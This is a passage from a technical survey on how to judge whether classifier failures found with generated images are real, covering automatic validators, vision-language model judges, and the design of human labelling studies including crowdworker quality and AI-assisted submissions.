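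The assumption about off-request images is too strict. The generator and the classifier usually learn from the same data, so the classifier will sometimes return the requested label for an image that doesn't match it. If it does so for half of the off-request images, the share of true failures in the 5% and 1% case rises from 16% to 28%. But these images can also hide classifier errors. If the tester asks for a 3, the generator draws a clear 8 and the classifier returns "3", the test passes even though the classifier is wrong.

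The experiments by Byun and colleagues show how small g can be and still do damage. Drawing latent vectors at random, they needed 300,256 digits to collect 1,000 apparent failures from a classifier with 99.15% accuracy. Human checkers accepted 663 of them. The 337 rejected images are only about one in 900 of all the digits drawn, yet they make up a third of the apparent failures, because the classifier's own errors were nearly as rare, at about one in 450. (These rates are approximate, since the program skips near-duplicates and nobody checked the images on which classifier and request agreed.)

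### Why a search collects the generator's errors

Random sampling can produce images that don't match their intended label, but it doesn't favor them. A search guided by the classifier's output rewards a latent vector that no longer produces a 3 just as much as one that produces a 3 the classifier gets wrong.

Byun and colleagues also searched for images that made the classifier uncertain, measuring uncertainty by how much its outputs varied when random neurons were switched off. A second term in the search objective favoured latent vectors near the centre of the VAE's distribution, where its images are most reliable. The search needed only 3,324 digits to collect 1,000 apparent failures, but the checkers accepted only 310 of them.

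The search produced about 42 times as many true failures per finished image as random sampling, but also about 185 times as many rejected images. On Fashion MNIST, the factors were 2.6 and 4.9. The search also took longer, at almost 18 minutes on MNIST compared with less than 6 for random sampling. Byun and colleagues concluded that random sampling was the better method, at least with this objective.

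The objective probably explains much of the gap. In their example of a latent space, the 4s and 9s overlap, and a point from the overlap can produce a digit that looks like both. A classifier should be uncertain about such an image, and the label given to the VAE means little. A search for confident mistakes might collect fewer of these images. Still, a tester who has measured g on randomly drawn images can't use that value in the formula for images found by a search, because the search changes the proportions by an unknown amount.

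### The argument that the classifier is to blame

The theoretical argument by Song and colleagues points the other way, towards blaming the classifier. It rests on their bound for a single layer of weights. Let the layer have m inputs and n outputs, with independent weights no larger than K, and let no input change by more than ε. Then with probability 1 − δ, the average change in the outputs is at most

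4εK √( m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n ) + εKm

Suppose ε is 0.1, K is 1 and δ is 0.01. The limit is about 11 for a layer that turns 100 latent numbers into the 784 pixels of a digit, and about 161 for a layer that turns those pixels into ten class scores. By this measure, the generated image should be more stable than the classifier's scores.

To extend the bound to real networks, Song and colleagues approximate each network near a given input by a linear one and treat the linear network's entries as independent, although lengthening a stroke changes a whole row of pixels together. They also compare two upper limits, both proportional to K, so the comparison requires the two networks to have weights of similar size. The argument concerns a typical change, but a search tries many changes and keeps an atypical one.

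Their results support the conclusion better than their argument does. People saw the intended digit in 87% and 89% of the failures found on two classifiers, far more than in the search by Byun and colleagues. But when the requested digit was 1, those rates fell to 48% and 57%. The bound can't explain the drop, because the numbers of latent entries, pixels and scores are the same for every digit. A more likely reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, so a small addition turns it into something else.

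The argument also doesn't give the probability that the classifier is at fault. Even if the classifier usually is, a tester can't use the argument to estimate how many of 1,000 apparent failures are real classifier errors.

### Filtering with a second classifier

If the request can't be trusted, a tester can try to filter out the off-request images automatically. Suppose a filter keeps a share r of the true failures and a share p of the off-request images. Among the images it keeps, the share of true failures is

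r(1 − g)e / (r(1 − g)e + pg)

With g = 5% and e = 1%, a filter that keeps 90% of the true failures and 10% of the off-request images raises the share of true failures from 16% to 63%. A filter that keeps 90% of both leaves the share at 16%. A tester therefore needs to know both rates, but studies of these filters often report only one or neither.

Another classifier can serve as the filter, keeping an image if it returns the intended label. Song and colleagues tried their confirmed digit failures on five other classifiers, which returned the intended label for 77% to 95% of the images, or 63% to 85% when the search had also added pixel noise. As filters, they would have discarded between 5% and 37% of the true failures. A developer may most want to see these discarded images, because both classifiers get them wrong, which points to a weakness in the shared training data.

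The experiment can't give a value for p, because people had already removed the images with wrong labels. The auxiliary classifier inside an AC-GAN is a poor choice for assigning labels, because the generator was trained to produce images that this classifier labels as intended. Song and colleagues hope that its errors differ from those of the classifier under test, but its errors would also need to differ from the generator's.

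Using the second classifier inside the search, as Song and colleagues did for house numbers and faces, makes p even worse, because the search will tend to find images that don't match the request but that the classifier accepts.

### Disagreement between classifiers

A tester can also do without a label by comparing the outputs of different models. In ordinary software, this is called differential testing. Testers run two programs that should do the same job and investigate wherever they differ. Byun and colleagues describe DeepXplore, one of the first tools for testing neural networks, as searching for images on which a committee of models disagrees.

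Duan and colleagues use two oracles of this kind for LATTE, their method of moving a seed image partway towards an image of another class. With one classifier, a test fails if the classifier's output on the generated image differs from its output on the seed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes this comparison as the usual way to detect errors in its field. With two classifiers, a test fails if they return different labels for the same image.

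The two-classifier version compares the labels that two classifiers give the same image. If the image has exactly one right label and the classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not the image matches the condition given to the generator. The comparison doesn't show which classifier is wrong, though, and it misses every image that both get wrong in the same way.

The weak point is the condition that the image has exactly one right label. Duan and colleagues tested two digit classifiers with accuracies of 99.04% and 98.67% on the ordinary test set, where they could disagree on at most 2.3% of the images. On 10,000 LATTE digits they disagreed on 2,756, or 28%. The two house-number classifiers could disagree on at most 8.3% of ordinary images, but they disagreed on 50% of the generated ones. Some of the increase must come from images that are harder but still clear, but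 an image that lies between two classes would also produce disagreement without either classifier being at fault.

Duan and colleagues need no label because they treat a changed output only as a sign that the classifier's decision is unstable. A developer may well want to know that a classifier's answer changes easily, but not every unstable decision is a mistake. A classifier should change its output at some point as an image of a 4 is turned into a 9.

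### Staying close to the seed

Many tools give a generated image the same label as its seed and limit the change between them, measured in the latent space, the generator's activations, pixels or another network's features. All these limits have the same weakness as pixel distance.

The tester has no rule for setting the limit. Song and colleagues let each latent entry move freely by 0.1 for digits and by 0.01 for house numbers. Even within the face dataset, they used 0.001 when the search aimed for the answer "male" and 0.1 when it aimed for "female". LATTE divides the path from the seed to the other image into ten steps and takes three by default. Duan and colleagues chose this setting by weighing the number of changed outputs against the distance from the seed in the features of DINOv2, a general image-recognition network. After five steps, the average distance was about 0.29 for digits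 and under 0.18 for ImageNet, so the same number of steps changes digits more than ImageNet images by this measure. An average distance is also little help in setting the limit without knowing how far apart a 4 and a 9 usually are.

Limiting activations has worked better on photographs. Riccio and Tonella compared SINVAD, the latent search by Kang and colleagues, with the activation perturbations by Dunn and colleagues. They attribute part of the difference in results to the second method keeping activations within the range seen in training. On ImageNet, people judged all 20 images from this method to be valid and correctly labelled. On house numbers, however, fewer than half of its valid images kept their label, so an image can evidently change from one digit to another while its activations stay within the normal range.

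The seed image can also be wrong from the start, since the usual check on it is the classifier under test. If the generator draws a malformed 5 and the classifier labels it a 5, every sufficiently similar image will be malformed too. Merabishvili and colleagues require the altered image to reach a structural similarity of 0.95 with the unaltered one and to stay within an L2 distance of 0.2. Among images generated without truncation that met these strict limits, two people accepted only 11 of 25 digits and 13 of 25 CIFAR-10 images, but 23 of 25 items of clothing.

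Combining several measures works better than relying on one, at least for altered photographs. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that inspects power grids and needs to know whether its software will work in Canadian snow. The company adds snow to photographs from South Korea, but some of the results are useless, such as a white-out in which even an expert could not spot a fault in the equipment. Earlier methods set a threshold on a single measure of similarity between the original and the altered photograph, but Ghobari and colleagues point out that such a threshold may not carry over to a new dataset.

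One program calculates 13 measures for each pair of original and altered images and trains a small classifier on them to predict whether a person would accept the alteration. It accepts the confident predictions, sends a batch of the doubtful pairs to a person, retrains on the answers, and repeats until no pairs are left. Its accuracy averaged 97% on two datasets, a 7.5% improvement over using the same measures without this loop.

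This is good evidence that a few human answers can accomplish a lot, but the method needs an original image to compare with. We know what a real photograph of a pylon shows. When the generator makes the whole image, the only original is a generated seed, and someone still has to confirm what that seed shows.

### Validators built from autoencoders

Automatic validators try to assess whether an image is valid without using a seed. The two best known, DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) and SelfOracle, train a VAE on the classifier's training images. The VAE reconstructs images poorly when they differ from those it was trained on, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image doesn't belong to the task.

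DAIV and SelfOracle differ in how they set the threshold. DAIV needs images clearly foreign to the task, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the value that best separates these from the training images. SelfOracle uses only the training images. It fits a Gamma distribution to their reconstruction errors, and the tester chooses what fraction of real images may fail. Riccio and Tonella set this to one in 10,000.

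One study compared two validators, SelfOracle and DAIV, with human judgment on images from five test generators. Two people judged each image, and the study excluded images on which they disagreed. On average, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, SelfOracle about 7 percentage points more often than DAIV. On digits from the two generators that use generative models, agreement was between 91% and 100%.

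These figures make the validators look better than they are, because most of the images were valid. A rule that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, averaged the same way. Testers need a validator to reject bad images, and the detailed results show that these validators seldom did.

| Images judged | Invalid according to people | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle |
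|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, generative tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| House numbers, generative tools | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, generative tools | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, other tools | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| House numbers, other tools | 49 | 40 | 29 |
| ImageNet, other tools | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Neither validator rejected any of the 26 invalid images that came from generative models. Most of the successes in the fifth row are not impressive either. DeepJanus, a tool that redraws digits from their outlines, produced black-and-white house numbers, and the validators rejected nearly all of them, including 46 that people could read.

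*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), which compares AI judges of generated pictures with human annotators, uses balanced accuracy, a fairer score when one class is much larger than the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good items that the judge accepts and the share of bad items that it rejects. SelfOracle accepted all 343 valid images from generative models and rejected none of the invalid ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

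Validators that use a VAE can misjudge images because of what the VAE learned from its training data. ImageNet contains so many edges, textures and colours that a VAE trained on it can rebuild almost anything. Some of the ImageNet images from SINVAD meant nothing to people, but the validators accepted them because they were made of familiar fragments. With digits, the validators reject valid images instead. Every training image has a black background, so they tend to reject digits with faint background noise, even though people can still read them. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 valid digits from DeepXplore, and DAIV rejected 65.

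Validators of this kind are especially poorly suited to generative tests because they check whether an image resembles the training data, and the generator has already learned to make images that do. Such an image can still show nothing, or show the wrong class. Neither validator checks the label. Both passed every house number from SINVAD, although people read only 9% of the valid ones as the intended digit.

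SelfOracle is still used despite this. *XMutant* (2025), a tool that chooses where to alter an image by analysing what the classifier attends to, uses it to check validity and cites its high agreement with people. The evaluation also used human assessors, who checked both validity and labels.

### Vision-language models as judges

The right label for a generated image depends on what the image shows, and a vision-language model can identify that. The model has also been trained on far more images than the classifier under test, so its mistakes should overlap less with the classifier's.

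*SafeFix* (2025) uses two such models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, to check diffusion-generated images before they are used to retrain a classifier. For each image, the program prompts for yes-or-no answers on whether the object has the requested attribute and whether it belongs to the intended class, and keeps the image only if every answer is yes. Both models are small, and the questions include the expected answer, wording that may make a yes more likely.

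Automatic checks of this sort still let errors through. In *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025), three people examined generated animal pictures that had passed automatic verification and found the intended feature in 84% of them. They found it in 92.5% of real photographs of the same animals, where a wing or tail may be out of view, so the generated pictures were about 8 points below the best rate one could expect.

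In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), two vision-language models and a trained human evaluator each scored generated images from 1 to 10 for how well they matched their descriptions. The models and the person disagreed on whether to keep or reject an image 14% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78.

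That level of agreement is respectable, and a second person might not have agreed with the first much more often. But the two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.88) than their average did with the human score (0.72), so the models seem to share tendencies that the person doesn't have. Agreement between a second model and the first is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

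A 14% disagreement rate is also hard to use because it combines good images rejected with bad images kept. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) comes closer to measuring the two rates used in the filter formula. It studies a vision-language model that trains on its own failures, many of which are actually faults in the stored labels, such as a missed object or a wrong colour. Three AI judges answer questions about each image without seeing the stored label or the model's answer. Each replies yes, no or uncertain, and two matching votes decide. Of 45,430 apparent failures, the committee kept 33%, flagged 58% because its answer contradicted the label, and set aside 9% as ambiguous.

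An audit of 100 cases found 45 errors by the model, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. The committee kept 30 of the 45 errors and rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels. The model's own confidence was a much less reliable sign of a wrong label.

If these rates carried over to generated test images, r would be 67% and p about 3%. With g = 5% and e = 1%, the share of true failures would rise from 16% to 82%. But the estimate of p is based on only one wrong label out of 37. The true value could plausibly be as high as 14%, which would put the share just under half. The committee also lost a third of the real errors, which may well be the images that are hard for every model.

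A tester who wants to rely on such a committee has to measure both rates by having people label a sample of images from the same generator and search. For simple tasks, it may be quicker to have people check everything. The yes-or-no checks of digits by Byun and colleagues took 1.7 seconds per image. At that rate, checking 1,000 apparent failures would take less than half an hour.

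## Setting up a human labelling study

In a labelling study, people look at generated images and report what they see. The tester has to decide what to ask, what else to put on the screen, how many people should judge each image and how to combine their answers. Each decision can change the share of apparent failures that count as true failures, so two careful testers could get quite different figures from the same images.

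### Choosing the question

If a task has only ten or so classes, the tester can let labellers choose from all of them, which avoids revealing the intended label. Song and colleagues put ten images on a page, each with a button for every class and an "N/A" button for images that look illegitimate or belong to no class. They chose digits and faces because those tasks suit this format, and avoided Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 because workers would find those labels more ambiguous.

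Without the "N/A" button, a worker who sees a meaningless blob would have to name a digit, and a random choice would match the intended digit 10% of the time. But a single "N/A" button doesn't separate images of other objects from images with no recognizable object.

In their 2020 study, Dunn and colleagues gave labellers four possible answers: the image shows the named class, it shows something else, it is unclear what it shows, or it shows nothing meaningful. These answers work for any number of classes, but the question has to include the name of the intended class.

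A yes-or-no question, such as "is this a 7?", also names the intended class. This is the quickest format, and took 1.7 seconds per digit in the study by Byun and colleagues, but it suggests an answer. For a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7, it will probably get more 7s than asking which digit the image shows. A worker who answers "yes" every time also makes the generator look perfect. To catch this, the tester can deliberately pair some images with the wrong class.

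ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to fit on a page, so testers give labellers a shortlist. Riccio and Tonella offered four answers: the expected class, the class the classifier predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects". Maryam and colleagues offered the expected class, the eight classes the classifier predicted most often for that task, and the same two options for images that matched none of the listed classes.

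A shortlist of labels can bias a labeller's answer. Suppose the generator is asked for a pizza but draws something closer to a quiche, and the classifier returns "bagel". A labeller with a free choice might say "quiche", but one choosing between "pizza" and "bagel" may choose "pizza" as the nearest fit, even though "Another real-world object" is the better answer. A longer list reduces this bias but takes longer to read.

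Repetition can also reveal the expected answer. To save computing time, Riccio and Tonella requested only pizzas from the ImageNet generators, so "pizza" was an option for every generated ImageNet image. An observant worker could have guessed that it was the expected label. Mixing in images of other classes and shuffling the order of the answers would make guessing harder.

### Whether to show the seed

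Dunn and colleagues first had five people judge whether each unaltered image showed the intended class. If a majority said no, the researchers skipped the image. Otherwise, the judges who had said yes saw the altered version beside the unaltered one and voted on it. Judges who didn't know a class, such as redshank (a wading bird), could click a button to open a web image search.

The first vote separates the generator's mistakes from the changes that the search made. In that vote, the judges rejected about 28% of the unaltered images, although the classifier had labelled them all as intended.

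The second vote is easier to bias. A judge who has just accepted a picture of a volcano, and can still see it, will recognise what is left of the volcano in the altered picture more easily than someone who sees only the altered one. The second vote also excludes judges who rejected the seed, who may well be the stricter ones. Both effects would tend to raise the share of altered images that pass.

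Whether judges should see the seed image depends on the aim of the study. They need it for comparison if the tester wants to know whether the search changed the class. The seed should stay hidden if the aim is to find out whether people would recognise the generated image on its own. A tester who needs both answers can use two separate groups of judges.

The second panel also varies in size, from three to five judges. Four judges can tie, so the tester should decide beforehand how to treat a tie.

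### How many judges, and how to combine their answers

Researchers have used two to five judges per image. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used three for each of 4,800 images. They made the images by altering the values that control StyleGAN's layers until a classifier of scenes, cars or cats misclassified the result.

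| Study | Judges per image | How the answers combine |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 5 | Majority vote |
| Dunn and colleagues, 2020 | 5 | Majority vote on the seed, then a majority of those who accepted it |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | 3 | Majority vote |
| Riccio and Tonella | 2 | Both must agree; the researchers set the other images aside |
| Maryam and colleagues | 2 | Both must agree; the researchers set the other images aside |

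To compare these rules, suppose that each judge answers yes or no and is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that the judges are independent, so one judge's mistake on an image makes another's no more likely. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

A majority of five is right if five, four or three of them are:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991

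Two judges are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. They disagree on the remaining 18%.

| Rule | Right label | Wrong label | No label | Answers needed per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1 |
| Two judges, disagreements set aside | 81% | 1% | 18% | 2 |
| Two judges, and a third if they disagree | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 2.18 on average |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 3 |
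| Majority of five | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 5 |

Excluding the images that assessors disagree on makes the remaining labels reliable, with 98.8% of them correct. But the excluded images are mostly the harder ones, so the result describes an easier set than the generator produced. Exclusion can also remove a large share of the images. Riccio and Tonella's assessors disagreed on 24% to 32% of the house numbers from each tool, and on half of the ImageNet images from SINVAD.

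A third judge who sees only the disputed images would avoid this with little extra work. When two people agree on a yes-or-no question, a third can't change the majority, so the labels are the same as if all three had judged every image.

Studies that set disputed images aside also differ in what they divide by when calculating the percentage of valid images. Riccio and Tonella divide by the number of images on which the assessors agreed. Maryam and colleagues divide by all the apparent failures, so a disputed image lowers the score as much as an invalid one. For SINVAD's house numbers, Riccio and Tonella's assessors agreed on 74 of 100 images and found 67 of them valid, which is about 90% of the agreed images but 67% of the full set. Anyone comparing the two studies has to convert their percentages to the same denominator first.

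With more than two possible answers, a vote can fail to produce a majority. Of five people, two might answer "4", two "9" and one "N/A". The tester can then treat the image as unlabelled or ask more people, but should decide which to do before seeing the votes.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The gain from extra judges depends on their errors being independent, but people who look at the same odd picture often misread it in the same way.

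Suppose 80% of the images are clear, and each judge is right about 98% of these. The other 20% are confusing, and each judge is right about only 58% of them. Each judge is still right about 90% of all the images. But a majority of three is right about 92% of them, instead of the 97% expected if all the images were equally hard, and a majority of five is right about 93% instead of 99%. Going from three judges to five gains less than one percentage point.

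When an image misleads most people, adding judges makes the majority vote less likely to be right. For example, if each judge has a 40% chance of being right, the majority vote is right 35% of the time with three judges and 32% with five.

Generated failures probably include many confusing images, because a search that stops just past the classifier's boundary often returns a shape between two classes. It is hard to tell from the votes how serious this problem is. In Song and colleagues' study, all five workers agreed on about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset. Five independent workers with 90% accuracy would all agree on 59%. The lower figures could mean that the workers were slightly less accurate than this or that some of the images were confusing. Adding more workers would only fix the first problem.

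### Checking the judges

Some people who do paid online tasks answer without looking at the images. Riccio and Tonella added one attention question to each survey, about an image with an obvious answer, and accepted answers only from workers who got it right. Maryam and colleagues did the same.

A single attention question will miss some people who click at random. They pass it 9% of the time if there are 11 possible answers, 25% if there are four, and 50% if the answer is yes or no. With three such questions, the chances of passing all three are 0.1%, 1.6% and 12.5%. Attention questions have to be easy to be fair, so they also can't identify someone who looks carefully but is poor at judging difficult images.

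A calibration run tests the whole procedure on images whose labels the tester already knows. Song and colleagues had workers label real MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. This is good evidence that the instructions and buttons worked. It is weaker evidence of each worker's accuracy, because the majority vote of five independent judges who were each right only 92% to 93% of the time would also be right about 99.6% of the time.

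Real digits are also easier to read than digits that a search has pushed towards another class, so 99.6% is probably an upper limit for the generated ones. A harder calibration set would include generated images that the tester's own team has labelled, including some that plainly show the wrong class. A yes-or-no study needs these wrong-class images, because if every calibration image shows the class that the question names, a worker who always presses "yes" gets a perfect score.

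Many testers also restrict who can take part. Riccio and Tonella required workers to have an approval rate above 95%, as did Maryam and colleagues. The approval rate is the share of a worker's earlier results that the people who set the tasks accepted.

The approval rate is only as reliable as those earlier decisions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that researchers routinely approve AI-assisted submissions. The record may also belong to someone other than the person doing the work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, people use Facebook to buy and sell worker identification numbers for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

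### Workers who hand the task to an AI

Workers can now give the images to an AI model instead of labelling them themselves. Anyone running a study today has to consider this, but it hardly affects the studies from 2018 and 2021, when no widely available chatbot could describe a picture.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a five-minute survey of 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all with approval rates above 98%. Detection rules flagged 8% of the Prolific participants as using a language model, compared with 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be chance. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were working together. Song et al., Poursaeed et al., Riccio et al. and Maryam et al. all recruited their judges on Mechanical Turk, so a tester who copies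 their set-up now may get much worse data than they did.

Attention questions offer little protection against AI agents that complete surveys on their own. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks across 6,000 trials. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that such agents pass ordinary attention checks about as well as typical participants.

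Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger of AI agents taking part in surveys and conflates distinct risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on another analysis, which found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated the data. Prolific employees, who have an interest in the answer, helped write both. But an experiment cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also favours the platform, since 98% of Prolific participants passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents could pass.

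Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 100 surveyed researchers who had collected free-text answers online, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Workers have less reason to use a chatbot for image labelling, because clicking a label is faster than consulting one, but this doesn't deter someone who has an automated agent do the whole task. The usual precautions also work less well for images. About a third of the researchers who took precautions had tried blocking copy and paste, but a worker can still take a screenshot of an image and give it to a chatbot.

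The worst outcome for a test oracle is that several workers label the images with the same model. Five votes would then be one model's answer repeated five times. The votes would be unanimous and the calibration run on real digits would look excellent, but the labels would come from a vision-language model, with the errors such models share, and the tester would not know.

A low number of failed attention checks may mean that participants were careful or that the checks were too easy. For example, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used three checks and excluded only 4 of 424 Prolific participants because of them.

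The safest remedy is to have people the tester knows label at least a random sample of the images and compare their answers with the crowd's. Some researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey already prefer a small in-house group. For simple tasks, such as reading digits, this takes little effort.

### How many images to label

Suppose a tester draws 100 apparent failures at random, and the judges find that 80 of them show the intended class. The share among all the failures is probably not exactly 80%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

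0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.80 ± 0.078

or about 72% to 88%. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. The Wilson interval, a more accurate formula for small samples, gives 71% to 87%.

Quadrupling the number of images halves the width of the 95% confidence interval. With 320 correct labels out of 400, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points takes roughly 1,540 images. Comparing two generators takes even more images. If 80 of 100 images from one generator have correct labels and 88 of 100 from the other do, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the two may be equally good.

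The approximation fails when every label is correct, because it gives a margin of zero. Riccio and Tonella's assessors accepted all 20 ImageNet images from the activation-perturbation method. An exact calculation puts the true share of correct labels between 83% and 100%, because a share of 83% would still produce 20 correct images out of 20 in about 2.5% of samples.

The sample size in the formula is the number of images, not votes. Five people judging 100 images give 500 answers, but these cover only 100 images. The interval accounts only for the error from sampling images at random. If the judges all misread the same kind of image, labelling more images narrows the interval without bringing it closer to the true value.

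### A separate test for realism

The tester needs to ask a separate question to find out whether generated images look real. Song and colleagues paired each generated digit with a randomly chosen real one and asked people which one was generated. Someone who can't tell them apart will be right half the time.

People picked out the generated digits 76.8% of the time for one classifier and 78.2% for another. For comparison, Song and colleagues also made misclassified digits by perturbing pixels, allowing changes large enough to fool the same classifiers about as often. People picked these out 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, respectively. If we assume that people either notice a flaw or guess, then for the first classifier they noticed one in about 54% of the pairs with generated digits and about 86% of the pairs with perturbed digits. The generated digits were therefore more realistic than the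 perturbed ones, but people could still often tell them from real digits.

Poursaeed and colleagues asked workers to label each image as real or fake, instead of comparing pairs. Workers called 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images real. The figure was 74.3% after the search altered fine details, and 70.8% after it altered broader features such as pose and colour. With 2,400 images in each group, the 0.4-point drop could easily be due to chance, but the 3.9-point drop probably isn't.

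This comparison with unaltered images isolates the effect of the search, but it doesn't show how realistic the images are overall, because people also call some real photographs fake. A score of 74.7% would be close to perfect if people called 76% of real photographs real, but poor if they called 95% of them real.

Neither test checks the label, since a realistic image can show the wrong class and an unrealistic one can show the right class. A tester who needs to know both whether an image looks real and what it shows has to ask the judges both questions, preferably on separate pages, so that suspecting an image is fake doesn't influence what they say it shows.

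## When judges disagree or no single label is right

More judges and better checks reduce careless answers, but careful people can still disagree about a picture. If three of five judges read a generated digit as a 4 and two read it as a 9, the majority vote is "4". Researchers hold three different views on how far a majority vote can determine the right label.

### What a vote settles

On the most familiar view, something other than the judges' vote determines the right label, and the vote is only evidence of it. A photograph shows a deer because a deer stood in front of the camera, so people who call a blurry copy a horse are wrong even if they are the majority.

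No real object determines the right label for a generated image, and using the intended label would make every apparent classifier failure a true failure by definition. It is better to ask what real images that look like the generated one would show. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) take this approach in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*. They call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero, given everything visible in the image. The right answer for a generated image may therefore be a set of class probabilities instead of one class.

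The second view is that the vote defines the label. Song and colleagues treat the majority vote of five workers as the ground truth. This is plausible for written symbols, since a 7 is a shape that readers take for a 7. But the label would then depend on which readers the tester happened to ask. If 60% of all readers would call a shape a 4 and 40% would call it a 9, a random panel of five would return "4" about 68% of the time and "9" the other 32%. One could reply that the whole population of readers defines the label, but then the five workers are a sample, and their vote is again only evidence of the label.

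The third view is that the right answer is the spread of human answers. A label that records this spread, such as 60% "4" and 40% "9", is called a soft label. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) argue that training on the most common answer alone is ideal only if every other class has a probability of zero. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) defends soft labels by arguing that lasting disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity, not incompetence.

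The share of votes a label gets is not the same as the probability that it is right. If 60% of real images that look like a given generated image show a 4, and every judge knows this, they will all choose "4" when asked for a single answer. Votes split only when judges differ, so they miss doubt that all the judges share. One way to capture this doubt is to ask each judge for more than a single label. The soft labels in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) combine "yes", "no" and "unsure" answers with a score for how uncertain each annotator was.

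### Digits, animals and medical scans

The three views give similar results for generated digits. Unlike a handwritten digit, a generated one has no writer whose intention could settle its label, so the label depends on how people read it. If careful readers split evenly between 4 and 9, there is nothing further to find out, and a classifier that returns either has made no clear mistake. The tester does have to decide whose reading counts, because many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke that Americans may read as a 7.

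A crowd can be wrong about which species of animal a picture shows. A photographed bird belongs to a species whether or not anyone recognises it. A generated bird doesn't, but experts can check whether it meets the criteria they use to tell species apart, such as leg colour. They may find that it mixes the markings of two species, so that neither name is right. People who don't know the criteria can only guess, so the spread of their answers isn't a useful soft label.

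Medical scans are the hardest case because radiologists cannot establish the correct diagnosis for a generated scan. A biopsy can show whether a real patient has cancer, regardless of how radiologists read the scan. A generated scan has no patient, so radiologists can only establish what they would report if they saw it. If a classifier trained on biopsy results had learned to use a sign that radiologists overlook, a test based on their votes would penalize it for detecting cancer better than they do. Testers can therefore use generated scans to check whether a classifier finds something a radiologist can point to, such as a visible mass, but not whether its diagnoses are correct. To test diagnoses, they would have to start from a real scan with a confirmed diagnosis and change only features that have no bearing on the disease.

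### Realistic or merely recognisable

The tester also has to decide which images count. Song and colleagues require realism, while Dunn and colleagues accept any recognisable image. The case for requiring realism is that failures matter little on images the classifier will never receive. But Song and colleagues' own argument for dropping distance limits also applies to unrealistic images, such as an odd-looking stop sign. They hold that any input can be a security threat if it fools the classifier without confusing people.

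Dunn and colleagues don't apply the requirement in their experiments either. People could often tell the generated digits from real ones, so many of the failures they counted would not qualify on a strict reading of the definition. To measure realism, they asked people which of ten digits was generated. If the generated images were perfectly realistic, people would fail to identify them 90% of the time. They failed about 50% of the time when the images were made against a provably robust classifier and 60% when they were made against an ordinary one.

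In practice, both teams counted recognisable images. That seems right for deciding whether the classifier made a mistake, because the label depends on what people can see in the image. Realism affects how much the mistake matters. But counting every recognisable image doesn't settle which images the classifier should be able to label. A cartoon goldfinch is easy to recognise, but whether a classifier of photographs should call it a goldfinch depends on what its developers meant it to do.

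### A contest that allows only clear images

Brown and colleagues tried to avoid such disputes in their bird-or-bicycle contest. At least three people judge whether each submitted image contains a bird and, separately, whether it contains a bicycle, choosing from four answers ranging from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". The instructions allow "definitely yes" only if the judge is confident that nobody else will say no. The image counts if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other.

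The object must also fill at least half the image, with no part hidden or cut off. Toys, paintings and sculptures don't count, but photorealistic renderings do, so generated images can qualify. A defender who finds an accepted image ambiguous can appeal to a review board, which may ask more people or decide itself.

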